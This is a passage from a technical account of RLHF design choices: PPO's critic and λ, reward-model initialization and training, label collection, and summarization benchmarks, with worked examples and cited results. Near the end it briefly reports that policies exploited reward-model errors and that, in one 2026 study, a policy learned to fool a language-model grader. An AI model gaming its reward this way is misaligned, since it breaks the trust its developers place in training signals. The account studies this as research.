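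The case for the KL penalty is therefore strongest when another model supplies the reward, such as a sentiment classifier, a reward model trained on preferences or a language model acting as a grader. For mathematical answers checked by rules, the only direct comparison covered here showed no gain in accuracy from the penalty, on models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. The large reasoning recipes succeeded without the penalty, but testing its effect at their scale would require running the same recipe with and without it, and measuring how many problems the model can solve over many attempts as well as on the first.

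## The separate critic

PPO uses a critic, a network that reads the text so far and predicts how much reward is still to come. The critic affects how efficiently PPO learns from the policy's reward, which the KL penalty changes. OpenAI's 2020 summarization team gave the critic its own parameters, made it as large as the policy and initialized it from the reward model. Later teams copied much of this arrangement, along with a setting called λ (lambda) that came from work on simulated robots and video games.

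### How a critic assigns credit

The simplest way to judge a token is by the score of the whole answer, but that score is noisy. Suppose nearly every summary of a certain post scores about 5. A summary that scores 4.8 is slightly worse than usual, yet this rule would still make it more probable. Only over many samples would the better summaries come out ahead, because their increases are larger. Subtracting the expected score of 5 gives −0.2, so the update makes the worse summary less probable right away. The subtraction reduces the noise, or variance, of the updates without changing their average, as long as the expected score doesn't depend on the token being judged.

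A critic supplies an expected score at every token. PPO usually turns these predictions into advantages through generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which John Schulman and coworkers introduced in 2015:

δ_t = r_t + γV_{t+1} − V_t

A_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

V_t is the critic's prediction just before token t, r_t is the reward attached to that token, and γ is the discount, which the founding papers on language models set to 1. δ_t measures how much the expected outcome improved or worsened when the policy chose the token. The token's advantage, A_t, is a weighted sum of δ_t and all the later δ values, and λ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how quickly the weights on the later values shrink.

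Suppose an answer has three tokens and earns a reward of 1 at the end, with no KL penalty:

| Token | Prediction before it | Surprise | Advantage at λ = 0 | Advantage at λ = 0.95 | Advantage at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.28 | 0.3 |
| Third | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

At λ = 1, the predictions in between cancel out, and each advantage is the final reward minus the prediction before the token. The second token gets 0.3, even though the critic's prediction fell after that token. At λ = 0, it gets −0.1. If the critic is accurate, the second token was a mistake, and setting λ = 1 credits it with the third token's improvement, but if the critic is wrong, setting λ = 0 penalizes a good token.

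Bootstrapping means using the critic's later predictions in place of the actual outcome. A lower λ means more bootstrapping, which reduces variance but lets the critic's errors bias the update. The critic learns by reducing the squared difference between its prediction, V_t, and a target, usually V_t + A_t. Because A_t depends on λ, with this target λ affects the critic's training as well as the policy's.

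### From one network to two

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used a single network for the policy and the critic. Stiennon and colleagues separated them because updates meant to improve the critic's predictions could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. Their evidence is one ablation, an experiment that changes a single component, in which separate networks got clearly higher scores than a shared one. The scores came from the reward model, not from labelers. Using separate networks also let the team initialize the critic from the reward model, which may explain some of the gain.

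The team noted that separate networks need more memory. PPO now had to keep four networks in memory at once: the policy, the frozen reference policy, the reward model and the critic. By a common rule of thumb, a network in training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, which covers its weights, its gradients and the running averages that Adam keeps. A frozen network takes about 2 bytes per parameter. With 7 billion parameters in each network, the policy and the critic need 112 gigabytes each because both are being trained, and the other two need 14 each. Removing the critic cuts the total from 252 gigabytes to 140, not counting the memory for the text itself. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, also puts the saving at close to half of a run's memory.

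That saving depends on the critic being as large as the policy, which the 2020 team chose but PPO doesn't require. The InstructGPT team used a 6-billion-parameter critic for all three of its policies, making it more than four times as large as the smallest policy and about a thirtieth the size of the largest. The team had found that training 175-billion-parameter reward models could be unstable, which made them poor starting points for a critic. In preliminary experiments, 6-billion-parameter reward models led to equally strong policies. Using one size also made the policies easier to compare. By the same rule of thumb, the critic took only about 3 percent of the memory for the largest policy. Teams that later dropped the critic to save memory could have tried a smaller one instead.

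### A value of λ that suited short summaries

Stiennon and colleagues set λ to 0.95 and give no reason. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) traces the value to research on simulated robots and Atari games. Rewards in those settings arrive throughout an episode and add up to a highly variable total, so reducing variance is worth some bias. By contrast, the reward model scores a summary only once, at the end.

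The effect of λ on that score is easiest to see with an uninformative critic, one that predicts the same value at every token. Every surprise except the last is then zero, and a token n steps earlier receives the last surprise multiplied by λⁿ. At λ = 0.95, a token 48 steps before the end receives about 8.5 percent of it, and the average over a 48-token summary is 38 percent. The 2020 summaries were shorter than that, so even the first word got a usable signal.

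At 1,000 steps, the strength is about 5 × 10⁻²³, effectively zero. Nearly all the signal stays in the last 100 tokens.

An accurate critic solves this problem because its predictions change as soon as the answer gets better or worse, so nearby tokens get the credit. But when the critic's own target uses the same λ, an uninformative critic has difficulty becoming accurate on long answers. Its target for an early token is almost identical to its current prediction, so it learns about the final reward slowly, from the end of the answer backward.

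Early researchers had little reason to notice any of this, since Ziegler's stylistic continuations were only 24 tokens long. A value from robotics happened to work on short text, and later teams applied it to much longer answers.

### Does the critic's starting point matter?

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) were early to question starting the critic from the reward model. A reward model learns to score complete answers, but a critic has to judge every partial one. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese chat model with the critic starting either from the reward model or from the SFT model with a new, random output layer. Both versions converged to similar results and differed mainly in how stable their metrics were at the start.

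They also tried critic pretraining, which means training the critic alone, before the policy changes, until its prediction error is close to zero. This made training more stable, and they recommended it as a general practice. Their final recipe starts the critic from the reward model and then pretrains it.

The team re-examined the inherited choice directly and found little wrong with it. However, it ran these comparisons on a subset of its data, stopped before the models reached their best results, and judged the starting points by training curves rather than by people's preferences.

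### Training without a critic

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued that most of PPO's components are unnecessary for preference training. PPO was designed for policies that start out random, where noisy updates can ruin training. A fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so its updates should be much less noisy, and accepting bias to reduce the noise further isn't worthwhile.

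They tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on Anthropic's dialogue data with λ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward rose with every increase in λ, up to 1, where there is no bootstrapping. Turning off PPO's clipping didn't hurt either, because clipping had affected less than 5 percent of each batch on average.

The simplest replacement they tried is REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. It treats the whole answer as one action:

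update = (R − b) × gradient of log π(y|x)

Here R is the reward for answer y after the KL penalty, and b is a baseline. Ahmadian and colleagues set b to the average of all rewards so far in training, which requires no critic. Every token in the answer has the same advantage.

A single running average is a crude baseline because some prompts are easier than others. In REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Wouter Kool and coworkers proposed in 2019, the policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's baseline is the average reward of the others. Suppose four summaries of a post receive rewards of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The best one's baseline is the average of the other three, 0.67, so its advantage is 1.33. The second has an advantage of 0, and the last two have −0.67 each. Because each baseline leaves out the answer's own reward, it doesn't depend on that answer, and the update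 stays unbiased. GRPO uses a similar group average.

Ahmadian's team compared these methods on the TL;DR summaries and on Anthropic's dialogue data, with GPT-4 as the judge. The figures are percentages of wins against the datasets' reference answers:

| Method | Learned critic? | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Yes, as a baseline only | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
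| REINFORCE with running average | No | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, two answers per prompt | No | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | No | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

The vanilla policy gradient is PPO with λ at 1 and no clipping. It uses its critic only to supply the expected score at each token. Moving from PPO to the vanilla policy gradient gained 2.8 to 20.3 points, and replacing the critic with a running average then gained at most 3 more. The critic therefore didn't help on these tasks, but most of PPO's shortfall seems to have come from how PPO used it. RLOO's further gain required generating more answers per prompt, which takes extra computing time.

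PPO's largest shortfall came on the dialogue task with Llama, where its answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with about 60 for RLOO, so that run may have failed in a way that better tuning would have prevented. The team also didn't check GPT-4's verdicts against human judgments or measure over-optimization. Still, the experiments cover two of the founding papers' datasets and are good evidence that preference training with short answers doesn't need a critic.

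### Repairing the critic for long reasoning

The inherited settings caused much more trouble when teams began training models to reason at length before answering. Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance used PPO to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems, with a program checking the answers. They kept λ at 0.95 and started the critic from a reward model. The policy's answers soon became much shorter, and it solved only 5.6 percent of AIME competition problems.

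The team found two causes. One was that the critic started from a reward model. Reward models tend to give unfinished answers low scores, so this critic's predictions rose as an answer grew, whether or not the reasoning was good. Training treated each rise as a sign that the answer was going better than expected, and these signals added up for earlier tokens. Training therefore favored early tokens over later ones, which shortened the answers.

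The other cause was the fading signal, which means even a tiny error in the critic can outweigh the real outcome. Suppose the critic's prediction rises by 0.001 with each token. At λ = 0.95, this adds about 0.02 to the advantage of an early token, while a final reward of 1, arriving 1,000 tokens later, adds 5 × 10⁻²³.

Their repaired version, value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), pretrains the critic on answers from a fixed policy, using the actual final rewards as targets. It also gives the critic and the policy separate values of λ. The critic's stays at 1 so that the final reward reaches every token undiminished, while the policy's can be lower to reduce noise. With answers limited to about 8,000 tokens, VC-PPO solved 41.9 percent of the AIME problems and GRPO solved 35.8 percent. At twice that limit, the scores were 48.8 and 38.9 percent.

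The amount of critic pretraining also mattered. In an early comparison, the score after 100 steps of policy training was 20.6 percent with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1 percent with 100 and 25.1 percent with 150. The team suspects that the 150-step version overfitted.

With the critic's λ fixed at 1, Yuan's team also varied the policy's λ. The AIME score was 34.3 percent at 0.9, 41.3 at 0.95, 41.9 at 0.99 and 29.4 at 1. The old value of 0.95 was therefore nearly the best for the policy, though the critic needed a different one. Ahmadian had found that 1 was best, but that experiment used standard PPO, which changed λ for the critic as well as the policy, and its answers were far shorter. Bootstrapping is more useful when the critic is accurate and the outcome is noisy, and both were true in Yuan's setup.

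Six weeks later, a larger ByteDance group that included all five of these authors published *VAPO* (2025). It keeps both repairs and makes the policy's λ depend on the answer's length, l:

λ = 1 − 1 / (α l), with α = 0.05

The rule gives 0.8 for a 100-token answer, 0.95 for 400 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. A token's advantage therefore depends mainly on surprises in roughly the next 5 percent of the answer, however long the answer is. The final reward still reaches the first token of a long answer directly at only about 2 × 10⁻⁹ of its strength, so the method relies on a well-trained critic to carry the information back.

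The group removed its changes one at a time, using the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and the 2024 AIME problems:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate values of λ | 33 |
| VAPO without the length rule | 45 |
| DAPO, which has no critic | 50 |
| Full VAPO | 60 |

Critic pretraining made the largest difference of any change. Zheng's team had found it merely helpful for stability, so the same inherited starting point did little harm in ordinary conversation but severe harm in long reasoning. The comparison with DAPO is less conclusive because VAPO also includes other additions, such as extra imitation of correct answers, and its team didn't test the full recipe with a group average in place of the critic.

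The inherited critic looks like what Liebowitz and Margolis called second-degree path dependence. Nobody working on 48-token summaries in 2020 had a reason to expect this failure, and λ is very easy to change once someone knows about it. The Open-Reasoner-Zero team, whose PPO recipe also had no KL penalty, made an even simpler repair by using the actual final reward instead of bootstrapping.

### When a critic repays its cost

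A critic can evaluate individual steps. If a long solution goes wrong in the middle, an accurate critic lowers its prediction there, and the faulty step gets a negative advantage. REINFORCE and RLOO give every token in the solution the same advantage, so they need many solutions to reveal which steps tend to fail. A critic also lets the policy learn from one answer per prompt. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites evidence from standard reinforcement learning that group averages generally can't replace a critic in assigning credit over time, though language models have done better without a critic than this evidence suggests.

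To find out when these benefits justify the cost, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Earlier comparisons had usually used a single batch size. Wei's team varied it, because larger batches average out noise but do nothing about a critic's bias. They describe this with an approximate formula for how closely an update points in the ideal direction:

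expected alignment = c / √(1 + ν/B)

B is the number of answers in the batch, ν measures the noise, and c is the alignment the method would reach with an unlimited batch, where 1 is a perfect match. Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 100 answers per batch, PPO's alignment is 0.57 and GRPO's is 0.30. With 10,000 answers, PPO's is 0.80 and GRPO's is 0.95. The two methods have equal alignment at 1,500 answers per batch.

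The runs mostly followed this pattern. On math problems, with a 3-billion-parameter model and answers of up to 4,096 tokens, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batch sizes of 4 and 16. GRPO tied or beat every version of PPO at batch sizes of 1,024 and 4,096. The team also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to complete tasks by typing commands into a terminal, with up to 64 turns per task. PPO led by as much as 5.9 points at batch sizes of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048.

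The results are similar when the methods are compared by the computation they use. On the terminal tasks, PPO with a batch of 128 matched GRPO with a batch of 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At the largest batch size, GRPO matched PPO with 18 to 29 percent less computation. A critic is therefore most useful when each attempt takes a lot of computation and the total available is small.

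The critics in these experiments were much better equipped than the one OpenAI introduced in 2020. Wei's team pretrained them, gave them a separate λ and gave them access to information hidden from the policy, such as the correct answer or the tests used for grading. For the terminal tasks, pretraining used 16,000 attempts. The PPO run with a batch of 128 used another 25,600, bringing the total to 41,600, well below the 102,400 in the GRPO run it matched. But the terminal results come from one training run per setting, and the rewards came from programs that checked the work. For rewards based on human preferences, Ahmadian's experiments are more relevant, and they favor leaving the critic out.

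The computing resources a critic needs are also changing. Wei and colleagues cite recent work on "mini-critics", which are smaller than the policy, and on SAPO, a method in which the critic shares the policy's main network. SAPO returns to the arrangement OpenAI dropped in 2020 after a single ablation.

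## The reward model's starting point and training

In OpenAI's recipe, the critic starts as a copy of the reward model, which starts as a copy of a language model. The reward model's starting point was different in each of the four founding papers on language models, but in all four it trained for a single epoch, or one pass through the comparisons. Researchers have since re-examined both choices.

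### Replacing the output layer

A language model converts the text so far into a list of numbers, and its output layer turns that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In the GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues used, the list has 1,280 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the output layer has about 64 million weights. For the reward model, they replaced that layer with one that has a single output and 1,280 weights. The new layer starts with random weights, while the rest of the network keeps its pretrained weights. Bai and colleagues also appended a special token to the end of each text and read the score there, which seems to improve accuracy.

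Stiennon and colleagues found that the random starting weights and the order of the data both affected the finished reward model, so they trained each reward model with several random seeds and kept the best one. The 2020 paper gives the distribution of the starting weights as N(0, 1/(d + 1)), where d is the length of the list. OpenAI's code uses a standard deviation of 1/√(d + 1). The two agree if the second number in the formula is a variance, as in most statistics textbooks. Programming libraries usually take a standard deviation instead, so anyone who enters the printed value gets weights that are 64 times too small for the 6.7-billion-parameter model, where d is 4,096. If the numbers in the list are typically around 1, the scores before training would be around 1 with the code's version and around 0.016 with the other. The founding papers don't report how much of this difference remains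 after training.

### Four starting points

Ziegler's team started the reward model from the same pretrained model as the policy. For the style tasks, that pretrained model had some extra training on novels. The team retrained the reward model 19 times during each summarization run, each time from this starting point. Stiennon's team started the reward model from the SFT model and doesn't report a comparison with starting from the pretrained model.

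The InstructGPT team writes in the main text that the reward model started from the SFT model, but in the appendix that the final version started from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3. The team had tuned this GPT-3 on nine public datasets, mostly tests of reading comprehension and reasoning. They explain that they used it "mostly for historical reasons" and that starting from plain GPT-3 or the SFT model gave similar results.

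This is one of the clearest cases of harmless path dependence in the founding papers, because the team that made the choice admitted where it came from and tested the alternatives. Someone who followed only the main text would have used a different starting point and probably lost nothing. But the evidence is a single sentence with no figures, and the team had a lot of data. Its labelers ranked answers to 33,000 prompts, which yields at least 198,000 pairs before ties are removed. The starting point should matter more when there are few comparisons.

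### Preference pretraining

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) added a stage called preference model pretraining between ordinary pretraining and training on human comparisons. Without paying anyone to label data, they collected millions of pairs of better and worse texts from Stack Exchange answers, Reddit comments and Wikipedia edits that reversed suspected vandalism.

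The team then fine-tuned the models on seven smaller datasets, including OpenAI's summary comparisons and five sets of ethical judgments. When they used 500 pairs for fine-tuning, the extra stage before it clearly improved the accuracy of models with more than about a billion parameters, but smaller models didn't seem to benefit. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still gained, but less.

The form of the web data also mattered. When answer A was ranked above answer B, the team replaced that ranking with two new pairs. In one, A labeled "good" is preferred to A labeled "bad", and in the other, B labeled "bad" is preferred to B labeled "good". The model therefore learns whether a label fits a text. Training on these pairs beat training on the plain rankings by an average of 5 percentage points with 500 fine-tuning pairs and 2 points with 5,000. The team argued that a model trained on rankings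 learns a detailed ordering of texts, which it has to unlearn when the next dataset orders them differently. An experiment with artificial data supported this.

Bai's team kept the stage in 2022, when its main dataset had about 140,000 comparisons. In the 2021 results, the benefit had already shrunk between 500 and 5,000 comparisons, so it may have been small at 140,000. Keeping the stage took little extra work because the company had already built it, and it might still have helped, but the 2021 results are weak evidence for using it with a large dataset.

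Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, returned to the idea with a different training task. They argue that no set of preferences can serve every purpose, because for any standard that ranks answers there is often an opposite one that reverses the ranking. Their method, POLAR, first trains the reward model to recognize whether the same language model wrote two answers. For each prompt, the team takes two answers from one model and one from another:

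loss = −log σ( r(A₁, A₂) − r(A₁, B₁) )

Here A₁ and A₂ come from the first model and B₁ from the second, and r(A₁, A₂) is the score of A₂ with A₁ as a reference. The formula is the usual pairwise loss, but the labels require no human judgment because the team knows which model wrote each answer. In the next stage, people rank three answers to a prompt. The best one becomes the reference, and training raises the score of the second-best above that of the worst. During reinforcement learning, the policy's reward increases as its answer gets closer to a reference answer.

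In the reported results, POLAR's 7-billion-parameter model chose the preferred answer on science and mathematics tasks 81.0 percent of the time, compared with 54.8 percent for leading reward models. On creative writing, the figures were 85.5 and 57.9 percent. Reinforcement learning with POLAR raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average score on 20 benchmarks from 47.4 to 56.3 percent.

Some of this improvement may come from the reference answers rather than the pretraining, since it is easier to grade a solution with a good one alongside it. The references also take work to produce, because every training prompt needs one from a person or a strong model. Still, these results are strong evidence that the starting point sometimes matters. InstructGPT's test compared three versions of one language model, none of which had learned to compare answers.

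### How large the reward model should be

The InstructGPT team kept its reward model at 6 billion parameters largely to suit the critic, because larger reward models trained less stably and greatly increased the compute PPO needed. The larger models could reach a lower validation loss (the loss on comparisons held back from training). A team that uses GRPO or another method without a critic has less reason to keep the reward model small.

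The reward model also had little room to improve on the usual measure, how often it predicted labelers' choices. In one test, several 6-billion-parameter versions predicted the choices of the labelers whose data trained them 72.4 percent of the time, while those labelers agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. A perfect model of the majority view could do somewhat better, but no model can predict all of the disagreement among individuals.

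Published results on size point in different directions. Stiennon's team trained seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the model's size raised accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points and doubling the data by about 1.1. For Anthropic's data on helpfulness, Bai and colleagues fitted this formula:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

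P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. Here doubling the data helps about twice as much as doubling the model, the reverse of OpenAI's finding. When Bai's team trained on OpenAI's summary comparisons, accuracy didn't follow a simple formula. Whether to pay for more labels or a bigger model therefore seems to depend on the dataset.

Accuracy on ordinary pairs also doesn't measure how well a reward model holds up when a policy is trained against it. Bai's team tested this by splitting its comparisons in half, training one reward model on each half, and using only one of them to train the policy. The two models' scores rose together for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit mistakes specific to that model. Larger reward models held up better. The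 test wouldn't reveal any mistakes the two models shared, but the result agrees with what Gao's team found using a "gold" reward model. InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model was a sensible compromise for one company's hardware in 2022, and there is no reason to treat that size as a target.

### One pass through the data

Ziegler's team had at most 60,000 labels and trained for one epoch to avoid overfitting, which means learning the peculiarities of the training examples instead of patterns that carry over to new ones. Stiennon's and Bai's teams also trained for one epoch. The InstructGPT team provides the most evidence for this choice, having found that validation loss quickly got worse with more than one epoch, while changing the learning rate by up to 50 percent made little difference.

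The team also found that the effect of a single epoch depends on how the pairs are grouped. A labeler's ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, and each answer appears in eight of them. At first the team shuffled all the pairs together, so a single epoch used each answer for up to eight separate updates, and the reward model overfitted. The team fixed this by training on all the pairs from a prompt together, which also saved computation because the network had to process each answer only once. Training for one epoch on shuffled pairs will bring back the overfitting that the one-epoch limit was meant to prevent.

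Validation loss can also exaggerate the damage. Suppose a reward model ranks 70 percent of new pairs correctly, with a gap of 1 between the two scores in every pair. Its average loss is 0.61. If further training widens every gap to 3 without changing any ranking, the model becomes overconfident and its loss rises to 0.95. The InstructGPT team saw something similar in supervised fine-tuning, which it ran for 16 epochs. Validation loss got worse after one epoch, but people preferred the models that had trained for longer. For the reward model, the team reports only the loss.

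Overconfidence causes problems in reinforcement learning because inflated scores weaken the KL penalty. A team can correct this by rescaling the scores, as Ziegler's team did, but rescaling can't correct wrong rankings.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested the one-epoch rule while building *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts for reward models. For most prompts, a reward model has to score one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time. The team trained its own reward models under controlled conditions and found that more than one epoch can help, "contrary to the accepted best practice". It measured accuracy, which doesn't penalize overconfidence, and this may explain part of the difference from InstructGPT. The finding shows that the number of epochs is worth tuning, though not that two or three are better in general. An extra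 epoch takes very little compute compared with a PPO run.

Small datasets and one team's loss curves supported the one-epoch rule. It seems to have spread through ordinary caution, and any team can still change it with one line of code.

### Matching the reward model to the policy

Each early team built its policy and its reward model from the same family of language models. They had no obvious reason to do otherwise, since they were using their own companies' models. That changed when researchers began to publish reward models that anyone could download.

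Malik and colleagues found that PPO could give much worse results when the reward model and the policy came from different lineages, even if the reward model scored high on the benchmark. They advise against simply picking the top-ranked reward model. They also found that models from the same family with different post-training produced reward models with different strengths. Using the same lineage for both models can therefore be a useful default, even though nobody planned it, and teams that drop it without noticing may blame the algorithm for the poor results.

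Anthropic's experiments had run into a related problem because nearly all of the comparisons involved answers from models with 52 billion parameters. The answers of much smaller policies therefore differed from those the reward model was trained on. Those policies still improved, but their training was less stable.

### When to collect the comparisons

As the policy changes, it starts to write answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Ziegler's team tried to solve this with online collection, in which labelers compare the current policy's answers throughout training. The alternative, offline collection, uses only answers from the original model.

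On the style tasks, labelers preferred the online version about half the time. For Reddit summaries, they preferred it 71 percent of the time according to the paper's introduction and 64 percent according to its table of results. For news summaries, they preferred it 65 percent of the time. Each comparison covered 1,024 texts, so chance in the choice of texts can't explain a result of 64 percent, but differences between training runs might. In the same table, a model trained on 60,000 labels beat one trained on 30,000 only 40 percent of the time, and the team warns that the online version's advantage on an automatic measure of summary quality could be "largely noise".

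Online collection was also hard to run. A bug in any part of the system stopped everything, and the team could often find the fault only by switching back to offline collection. Quality control was an even bigger problem, because by the time the labeling company identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have trained on that person's choices. The team concluded that the right compromise would be to collect labels in batches and keep the reward model frozen while the policy trains.

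Stiennon's team switched to collecting labels in batches in 2020, and the quality of the labels improved. In 2019, labelers had picked the same answer out of four as the researchers between 38 and 46 percent of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other about 60 percent of the time. In 2020, with two answers to choose from, labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. The switch to batches explains only part of the improvement, because the team also trained and monitored its labelers.

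Anthropic then revived much of the online approach in a more manageable form, retraining its models weekly. In each round, Bai and colleagues retrained the reward model from scratch on the old and new data together. Because reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers more alike, they gave crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once.

They also ran the controlled experiment that was missing in 2019. One policy learned from about 44,000 comparisons of answers from the initial model. The other learned from the same number of comparisons, split equally between answers from the initial model, answers from a model that used an early reward model to select its best ones, and answers from the weekly policies. All other settings were the same, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This is good evidence that comparisons between better answers are more useful than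 extra comparisons between mediocre ones. The experiment can't show how much the weekly updates contributed, because it had only one run of each kind and mixed two sources of better answers.

The field did reconsider its early choice of online collection. OpenAI gave it up because of its practical problems, and Anthropic found a schedule that avoided most of them. The InstructGPT team took most of its comparisons from supervised models and some from PPO policies, so the best-known recipe stayed close to the offline version.

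### Sharing a network and describing faults

Ziegler's team had two other ideas that didn't become part of the standard recipe. One was to use a single network for the policy and the reward model, with a separate output for each. This would save computation, and the team hoped that the reward model would improve along with the policy and become harder to exploit. Several attempts failed. The policy trained on 2 million texts, while the reward model had at most 60,000 labels. Keeping the reward model up to date required many passes through those labels, so it overfitted.

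DPO later combined the two roles differently, and it avoids the imbalance by training only on the comparisons. Askell and colleagues succeeded with a milder form of sharing. They trained their reward models to imitate the better text in each pair as well as to score it, which helped preference pretraining carry over to new datasets.

The other idea was to ask labelers what was wrong with a summary, or how they would correct it, rather than which summary was best. Two careful people can reasonably disagree about whether an inaccurate summary is better than one that leaves out the main point, but they are more likely to agree that each fault exists.

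The later OpenAI teams used parts of this idea, though mainly to check their work. Stiennon's labelers wrote down their interpretation of each summary before they saw the post, which exposed ambiguous wording. Labelers also made small corrections to summaries, which the team used to test the reward models. The larger model preferred the corrected version 82.8 percent of the time, close to the 84.1 percent for a separate group of people. But when the correction made the summary shorter, the model preferred it only 62.6 percent of the time, against 76.4 percent for people, which showed a bias toward longer summaries that overall accuracy would have hidden. InstructGPT's labelers filled in a checklist of faults for each answer, such as invented facts or a failure to follow the instruction. In both projects, the reward model's loss used only which answer the labeler preferred.

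### Alternatives to a single learned score

Ziegler's team first asked labelers to rate texts from 1 to 10, which should provide more information than comparisons. The team switched to comparisons because good labelers used the scale differently, their standards shifted as the policy improved, and careless workers could escape detection by answering 7 or 8 every time.

Choices between answers are also less informative when two answers are equally good. InstructGPT's interface encouraged labelers to mark ties, but the team dropped them before training, so the reward model had no direct evidence that any two answers deserved the same score. Malik and colleagues test how reward models handle ties with questions such as naming a color of the rainbow, which has seven correct answers. A good reward model should score all seven above any wrong answer, with only small gaps among them. If the gaps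 are large, reinforcement learning will push the policy toward one correct answer for no good reason.

A simpler alternative omits the score layer. Askell and colleagues trained a language model to imitate good answers, then ranked new answers by the average probability it gave to their tokens. This worked about as well as a reward model on tasks with a right answer, such as writing code that passes its tests, but the reward model was far more accurate on tasks where answers are only better or worse, such as summarization. The founding papers mostly dealt with such tasks, so this result supports their choice of a learned score.

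A more recent alternative is to have a language model give its verdict in words, either by choosing among the answers or by rating each one. RewardBench 2 includes both kinds of reward model. The figures below are percentages from the June 2025 paper:

| Reward model | Form of the verdict | Average | Mathematics | Precise instructions | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | Single score | 84.1 | 77.6 | 66.3 | 98.4 |
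| LMUnit, 72B | Generated text | 82.1 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 96.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Generated text | 79.5 | 89.8 | 61.9 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Generated text | 76.5 | 74.9 | 41.9 | 86.2 |

A single-score model with 8 billion parameters had the best overall result, even though the team tried two kinds of prompt for each language-model judge and reported the better result. Gemini led by 12 points in mathematics, perhaps because a model that generates text can work through a solution before judging. The older single-score design was still competitive in mid-2025, and it used much less computation per answer because it reads each answer once and writes nothing. General-purpose models have improved a great deal since then, so the ranking may well be different now.

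These scores measure whether a reward model can pick the right answer from a fixed set, which is easier than staying accurate when a policy's training exploits its mistakes. Dou and colleagues object that language-model judges pass on their biases and often give unreliable rewards. In Ackermann's 2026 experiments, a policy learned to fool a language-model grader, which gives this concern some support.

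## Summarization as the standard test task

OpenAI developed much of this method using short summaries of Reddit posts, and researchers still compare new training methods on the same posts. Summarization suited OpenAI's research question in 2020, but it is a much poorer test for some later questions.

### Why OpenAI moved from news to Reddit

Stiennon and colleagues chose summarization because researchers had long studied it and because they believed that measuring a summary's quality required human judgment. The usual automatic measure, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one. ROUGE scores matched the labelers' preferences about 57 percent of the time when comparing summaries from the team's supervised models, but no more often than chance for summaries from a preference-trained model.

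The more common dataset at the time was CNN/Daily Mail, which pairs news articles with the highlights that news sites published alongside them. Its weakness is that a program can do very well by copying an article's first three sentences. On a seven-point scale, Stiennon's labelers gave those sentences an average of 6.23 and the highlights 5.54. The copied sentences were about 50 percent longer, but the team estimated they would still have scored 5.68 at equal length.

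The team reviewed 143 of these comparisons to check for labeler mistakes. In 20, labelers had preferred the copied sentences by at least three points. In 13 of those 20, the highlights left out a key point, probably because their writers expected readers to have seen the headline. In 10 of the 20, the highlights contained information that wasn't in the article. A model that imitated the highlights perfectly would do no better than copying, which makes it hard to show that one training method beats another.

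TL;DR stands for "too long; didn't read", which Reddit users write before a short summary of their own post. The full collection has about 3 million posts. Stiennon's team removed duplicates, kept only forums that a general reader could follow, and dropped posts that were longer than 512 tokens or dealt with topics such as suicide. This left 287,790 posts for reinforcement learning, which doesn't need a human-written summary. For supervised training and evaluation, the team kept only the 123,169 posts whose summaries had 24 to 48 tokens. The limit made human and model summaries easier to compare, and it removed very short summaries, which were usually poor. The team also released 64,832 comparisons by its labelers.

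About two thirds of the posts concern relationships, and 54 percent come from one forum, r/relationships. Despite this narrow subject, the training carried over to news. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit scored 5.25 on news articles, close to the 5.40 of a model of the same size trained on the highlights, although the Reddit model's summaries were only about 60 percent as long.

### The smart copiers

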